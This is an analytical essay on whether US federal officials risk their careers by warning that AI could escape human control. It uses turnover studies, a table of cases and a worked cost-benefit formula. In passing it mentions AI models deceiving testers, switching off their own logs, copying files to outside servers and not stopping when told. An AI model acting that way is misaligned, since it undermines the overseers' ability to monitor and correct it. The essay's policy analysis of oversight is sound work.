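Officials often leave or drop a subject before anyone punishes them. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied departures using personnel records for millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. After presidential elections, senior career employees left at higher rates, especially early in a term and in agencies whose usual outlook differed from the new president's. They also found signs that some executives one level down stayed longer, hoping to fill the vacancies.

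In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify individual employees' parties. Political appointees came and went with their party's presidents, but civil servants as a whole did not, and at any given time a large share of them worked for a president of the other party.

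The two findings are compatible because senior executives are a tiny part of the civil service, so many departures among them would barely change the total. Those departures would still matter for AI, since executives decide which subjects their offices work on.

Spenkuch and colleagues then asked whether the people who stayed worked as well. They compared the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, under presidents of both parties. When the president belonged to the other party, an officer's cost overruns were higher by about 8% of the average overrun. The evidence suggested that low morale was the reason, with officers less motivated to pursue the agency's mission.

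An analyst with low morale might write fewer warnings, or chase fewer odd results in a model's logs, without feeling afraid. This is a guess, because unwritten warnings are harder to count than overspending on a contract. The study also sorted officials by party rather than by their views on any issue, so a registered Republican who feared losing control of AI would be classed as well matched with Trump, however uncomfortable he was after the "hoax" posts. However, Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the civil service throughout the period, so a suspicious superior who assumed that a worried analyst was a Democrat would often be right by chance.

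Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) used a 2014 survey of federal executives. It found that career executives were more inclined to leave and put less effort into building expertise where political appointees had taken over more of the influence on policy. It is hard to be sure which came first, since presidents may tighten their hold on agencies whose staff are already unhappy. But it is plausible that politicization discourages expertise, because officials have little reason to spend a year learning to test AI models for deception if they expect superiors to ignore the results.

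The government was short of people with AI expertise by the autumn of 2026. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in October, argued that any collective effort on AI had to include rebuilding the government's expertise. Layoffs and the much higher salaries at AI companies could explain the shortage even if no one lost a job over their views on AI.

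Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects to measure, because researchers have to ask people about it. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of Trump, sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies. Roughly one in five respondents said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, although nobody had explicitly ordered them to. A similar share said someone had asked them to leave the phrase out.

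Only about 7% of the scientists replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so the true share across the agencies could be much lower than a fifth. Even so, about 700 people reported censoring themselves without an order. An official who has read Trump's posts about AI might do the same, knowing the president's opinion even though no rule forbids speaking.

None of these studies measured warnings about AI, and all of them used data from before the administration moved the 8,000 posts or called AI risk a hoax. More recent evidence is harder to get from the government because OPM cancelled the 2025 round of its annual survey of federal employees. A new survey of serving officials would also miss anyone who had already left or decided not to apply.

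## What speaking up costs, compared across the cases

The table lists the main cases by date. The last column separates penalties for what someone said from penalties for a past employer or for having served under another president.

| Case | Warning or tie | Stated reason | Outcome | Did the content of a warning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod Schoonover, State Department analyst, 2019 | Wrote that climate change could do "possibly catastrophic" harm | His testimony was not the agreed position of the agencies or the administration | The White House kept his written statement out of the record, and he resigned | Yes, for the statement. Nobody is known to have threatened his job |
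| Paul Christiano, AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Ties to effective altruism, and a public 50% estimate of doom | Anonymous staff reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity | He got the job | No penalty. The objection was mainly to his ties |
| Pentagon climate research, 2025 | The subject itself | "Unrelated to the Department's mission" | The Pentagon cancelled 91 studies on climate and social science but kept work on resilience | Yes, though the target was research, not a person |
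| AI Safety Institute, 2025 | Its link to Biden and the word "safety" | "Censorship and regulations" | New name, but testing continued | In part. The name went and most of the work stayed |
| Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, Defense Intelligence Agency, 2025 | His agency contradicted Trump on the strikes on Iran | None in any detail | Hegseth removed him | Possibly. The timing suggests it |
| Gen. Randy George, Army chief of staff, 2026 | Had been an aide to Biden's defense secretary | No specifics | Hegseth fired him | No. Service under Biden is the likelier cause |
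| Anthropic, 2026 | Refused a contract term and criticised the Pentagon publicly | Risk to the supply chain | Two designations, of which one court rejected one and another court upheld the other | One court found retaliation for criticism. Neither found a penalty for predicting catastrophe |
| Collin Burns, CAISI, April 2026 | Had worked for Anthropic | "A different direction" | The department replaced him within days | No. The tie is the best explanation |
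| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary, 2026 | Warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could harm the financial sector | Not applicable | The White House reopened contact with Anthropic | No penalty. The warning worked |
| Chris Fall, CAISI, July 2026 | None reported | The post was "always intended to be temporary" | He resigned | No sign of it |

In two of these cases, both about climate change, officials clearly acted against a warning because of its content. They may have done the same in removing Kruse. The government is not known to have penalized a serving official for predicting that people could lose control of AI.

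That should reassure a worried analyst only a little, because hardly anyone has tried it. None of the officials in the table is known to have told superiors that AI might escape human control. Even if ten serving officials had done so and kept their careers, that would be too few to tell a small risk from a serious one. If each had run a 15% risk of losing their career, there would still have been about a one in five chance that all ten would keep theirs.

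Ties to the wrong organization have been more dangerous so far. Burns's link to Anthropic is the clearest example, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* also gives it as the reason for his removal. How much a tie matters also depends on the department. At the Pentagon, Emil Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the commerce secretary made peace with the company in early September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he was glad Anthropic had settled its problems with the rest of the government, but the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

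Many of the stated reasons explain little. When a department says only that it wants "a different direction", colleagues have to guess what went wrong, and a nervous one will probably guess something that applies to him. A published rule against hiring from Anthropic would be harsh, but everyone else would know it didn't apply to them.

### The arithmetic of a warning

A simple formula helps to explain why two officials with the same fear may act differently:

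value of speaking = p×B − q×C + r×F

Here p is the chance that the warning changes a decision, and B is how much that change is worth to the official. The chance of a penalty is q, and C is how much the penalty would harm the official. The chance of a change of administration is r, and F is the credit the official would get from the new administration, or the blame if F is negative. Staying silent has a value of zero.

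The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates for any real official. B is 10 and C is 20 throughout.

| Situation | p | q | p×B | q×C | r×F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning, tolerant superiors | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | left out | +0.6 |
| Plain warning, hostile superiors | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 3.0 | left out | −2.0 |
| The same, with r = 0.5 and F = 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
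| Worded as a cyber threat, hostile superiors | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.6 | left out | +0.2 |

The official holds the same beliefs about AI in the top two rows, which differ only in the chance of a penalty. Silence becomes the better choice once that chance passes 5%, or 10% if the official hopes for a friendlier administration.

Ten warnings without a penalty could not rule out a 15% risk, so real officials have to guess whether q is above or below the limit. Their guess matters more than the true figure. A president's posts or a colleague's unexplained removal can raise their estimate even if nobody is ever penalized for a warning.

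If a warning prevented a disaster, the public would gain enormously, but the official alone would bear the penalty and might count only a small share of the public's gain. A sensible official could therefore stay silent when almost everyone else would want her to speak. In addition, p and q tend to move in opposite directions, because a superior who thinks the danger is a hoax is less likely to act on a warning and more likely to resent it. If p falls to 0.05 in the second row, the value drops to −2.5.

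A warning can also have little chance of success for reasons unrelated to politics. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the government or still did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. They also thought the government had no mechanism for acting on a sign that it was losing control of AI, so an official who says nothing may not know whom to tell.

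The survey probably overstates how common the worry is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, got 111 completed responses from 350 invitations, and had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. But many respondents were serving officials, according to one of the researchers in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The survey also closed in July, before the hack of Hugging Face and Trump's "hoax" posts. All answers were confidential, and people may say things in confidence that they would not put in a signed memo, so the survey is better evidence of what officials think than of what they say at work.

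### Three officials under three administrations

The first case is a career scientist with tenure who tests AI models. Under Biden she could cite the president's order, so her superiors were likely to tolerate a warning. But if she had thought carefully about the next election, she would have made the last term negative. With r at 0.5 and F at −2, her +0.6 becomes −0.4. In January 2025, people who had tied their work to Biden's order learned that the association could count against them.

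Under Trump, she is more likely to lose an interesting project than her job. If that lowers C from 20 to 5, a plain warning is worth +0.25 even with a 15% chance of a penalty, so she should often speak in cases where an official with more to lose should stay quiet. If the administration has moved her post into Schedule Policy/Career, where she can't appeal a dismissal, C rises back towards 20.

A colonel awaiting promotion has more to lose, because one lukewarm evaluation can end his prospects. Under Biden he had little reason to expect trouble, but anything he published in 2024 would still have been easy to find when Hegseth was intervening in promotions. Under Trump he also has to consider Michael's views. Claims Journal reports that after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Michael told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and attributed the reaction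 to "fear of change". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms.

The colonel also has to worry about the press. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* reports that Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia over what an official said were leaks to the media. That case was not about AI, but if a newspaper obtained the colonel's memo, his superiors could punish him for the leak without mentioning what he wrote.

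His safest course is to wait for or seek an assignment, such as work for the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI. According to ABC News, Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, and in September he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". If an assignment lowered q to 0.03 and left p at 0.1, a plain warning would be worth +0.4, more than the reworded one.

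A political appointee is easier to fire than either of them but may be much more likely to be heard. Bessent, for example, could take his concern straight to the White House chief of staff. If such access raised p to 0.3, the appointee would break even at the same 15% risk. He also has less to lose as time passes, since a Trump appointee's job will normally end by January 2029 anyway. A Biden appointee had similar access but could expect no reward from Trump.

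A future Democratic administration might reward people who warned of loss of control while Trump was calling it a hoax, since most Democrats in Congress whose views are on record are critical of AI. But the administration might just as easily distrust them. Effective altruism has critics on the left too, and the Democratic donor who spoke to Curi and Caputo called what its members say about AI safety "bullshit". The donor had a financial interest in AI, but donors can influence whom a president hires.

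If reward and distrust are equally likely and equally large, F averages zero and the hostile case returns to −2. Even a grateful president could do little for a colonel who had retired after being passed over by a board in 2027. The scientist would still be in her job, so she has the most to gain from waiting. A Trump appointee would probably be out of government whatever he had said, and would have to seek credit elsewhere.

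### Whether leaders may choose people who agree with them

Some of these penalties may be legitimate. Voters elected a president whose platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and he can't carry out his policy through people who are trying to slow it down. A testing director who thought the race with China was reckless could quietly delay the policy by choosing slow tests or writing alarming summaries.

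Experienced people disagree about the policy. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 32% leaned towards safety over speed, 29% towards speed, and 38% wanted a balance. One respondent complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this limited innovation. A president who shares that view is entitled to hire people who hold it.

This argument is convincing for political appointees, whose jobs exist so that elected leaders can choose who holds them. It is much less convincing for career staff, whom agencies must by law judge on merit. It hardly applies to findings, such as whether a model switched off its own logs, because winning an election doesn't give leaders that knowledge. Elected leaders should still decide how fast the United States builds AI.

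Forecasts are harder to classify, because a prediction that people will lose control of AI combines evidence with personal judgement and usually implies a policy. Leaders can still reject the forecast and the policy it implies without punishing the forecaster.

The main reply to the objection is that leaders who penalize warnings hear fewer of them and learn less from silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, that analysts will notice if it is, and that they never raise false alarms. If they report danger 80% of the time, a leader who hears nothing can lower his estimate of the danger to about 8%. If fear cuts their reporting to 20%, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 26%, which gives him almost no reason to feel reassured.

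Making warnings risky to give can help leaders sort through the many weak ones they receive, because someone who risks a promotion to give a warning probably means it. But whether the risk deters people depends on how brave they are and how badly they need the job, which have little to do with whether they are right. A leader who wants fewer false alarms would do better to ask for evidence.

The right to choose loyal staff is therefore a good defence of replacing a political appointee but a poor defence of marking down a major for his analysis. Burns's case is less clear, because his conflict of interest would have been a fair reason to replace him if the department had cited it. Whether a penalty would be fair makes little difference to an official deciding whether to speak, because it would do the same harm either way.

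### "Security" instead of "safety"

Since 2025, officials who want to raise these risks have often heard that they should talk about "security" instead of "safety". In the worked example, this rewording raised the value of a warning from −2 to +0.2. With tolerant superiors, however, the plain warning had a value of +0.6, so rewording it would have been a mistake. In the example, rewording is better only when a plain warning carries more than a 4% chance of a penalty.

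The example also assumed that rewording a warning makes it slightly less likely to succeed, but rewording could make success more likely. In the survey, 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI, while 39% chose people gradually ceding agency to AI. A memo about hackers therefore starts with a threat that most of that audience already worries about.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is a skilful example of the approach. It lists automated cyberattacks, biological risks and then "potential loss of control". It presents risk management as a condition of American leadership, and warns that a disaster could set AI back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. It even proposes a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary agreements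 fail.

Egan and colleagues also asked for CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, but Trump's June order gave the main tasks to other agencies. Senator Budd, too, based his request that CAISI resume publishing on security and competition, but the request had not succeeded by November, according to ABC News. Both outcomes may have had other causes, but careful wording evidently wasn't enough to get either request granted.

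The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that listeners will see through the switch from "safety" to "security". He imagines "Paul, head of AI security", asking Congress for the same limits that "Saul, head of AI safety", used to ask for. People soon notice, and Paul has to explain how security differs from safety. Leicht warns that Paul's answer cannot be that "security sounds great to Republicans".

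One of Leicht's readers offered Paul a better answer. Safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the harm others might do to us. An AI that slips out of control is a potential adversary, so loss of control falls within a security agency's ordinary work. The distinction is partly salesmanship, since people who work on AI safety have always worried about harm to themselves too. But it could change what an agency does, because an office that treats a model as a possible adversary would restrict its access and watch its behaviour, as it would with an employee it didn't fully trust.

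The damage from Leicht's charge depends on who is speaking. An intelligence officer with no history in AI safety doesn't look like Saul, and "security" is the word she would use anyway. A former Open Philanthropy fellow does look like Saul, and a suspicious superior may treat the new vocabulary as a disguise. Rewording a warning therefore gives people like the fellow the least protection, although they need it most. If seeing through the disguise raises the chance of a penalty from 3% to 25%, the reworded warning stops being worthwhile once the chance that the superior will see through it exceeds about 5%.

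A better choice of words also cannot settle a real disagreement. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios in June that the administration and Anthropic seemed to "speak in different languages", but the same source also faulted Anthropic for not appreciating their "ideological differences". Another of Leicht's readers quoted a history of the 1950s debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists with moral objections to the bomb found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to have influence. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban would work, which weakened both the proposal and the public's view of scientists as objective. An official who defends AI controls as a way to beat China may get a similar answer from an engineer who says the controls will slow America down.

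Rewording a warning can also change which decision it affects. A superior who reads only about hackers may act only against hackers. If the better decision is worth 10 but the one he makes is worth less than 7.5, the reworded warning in the example is no longer worth giving.

Official vocabulary also changes. In November 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's main AI office had become the "Super Intelligence Office". A memo written in this year's approved terms may sound disloyal next year. An official can instead write "The model copied its files to an outside server", which will mean the same thing under any president and doesn't require the word "safety" or "security".

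An official can also lead with the threat to the network and then add one plain sentence saying the model might not stop when told to, much as Egan and colleagues put loss of control after the more familiar dangers. If that sentence restored p to 0.1 and raised q only to 0.04, the warning would be worth +0.2, the same as the purely cyber version. The superior would also know what to test for, and a later administration could see what the official had warned about.
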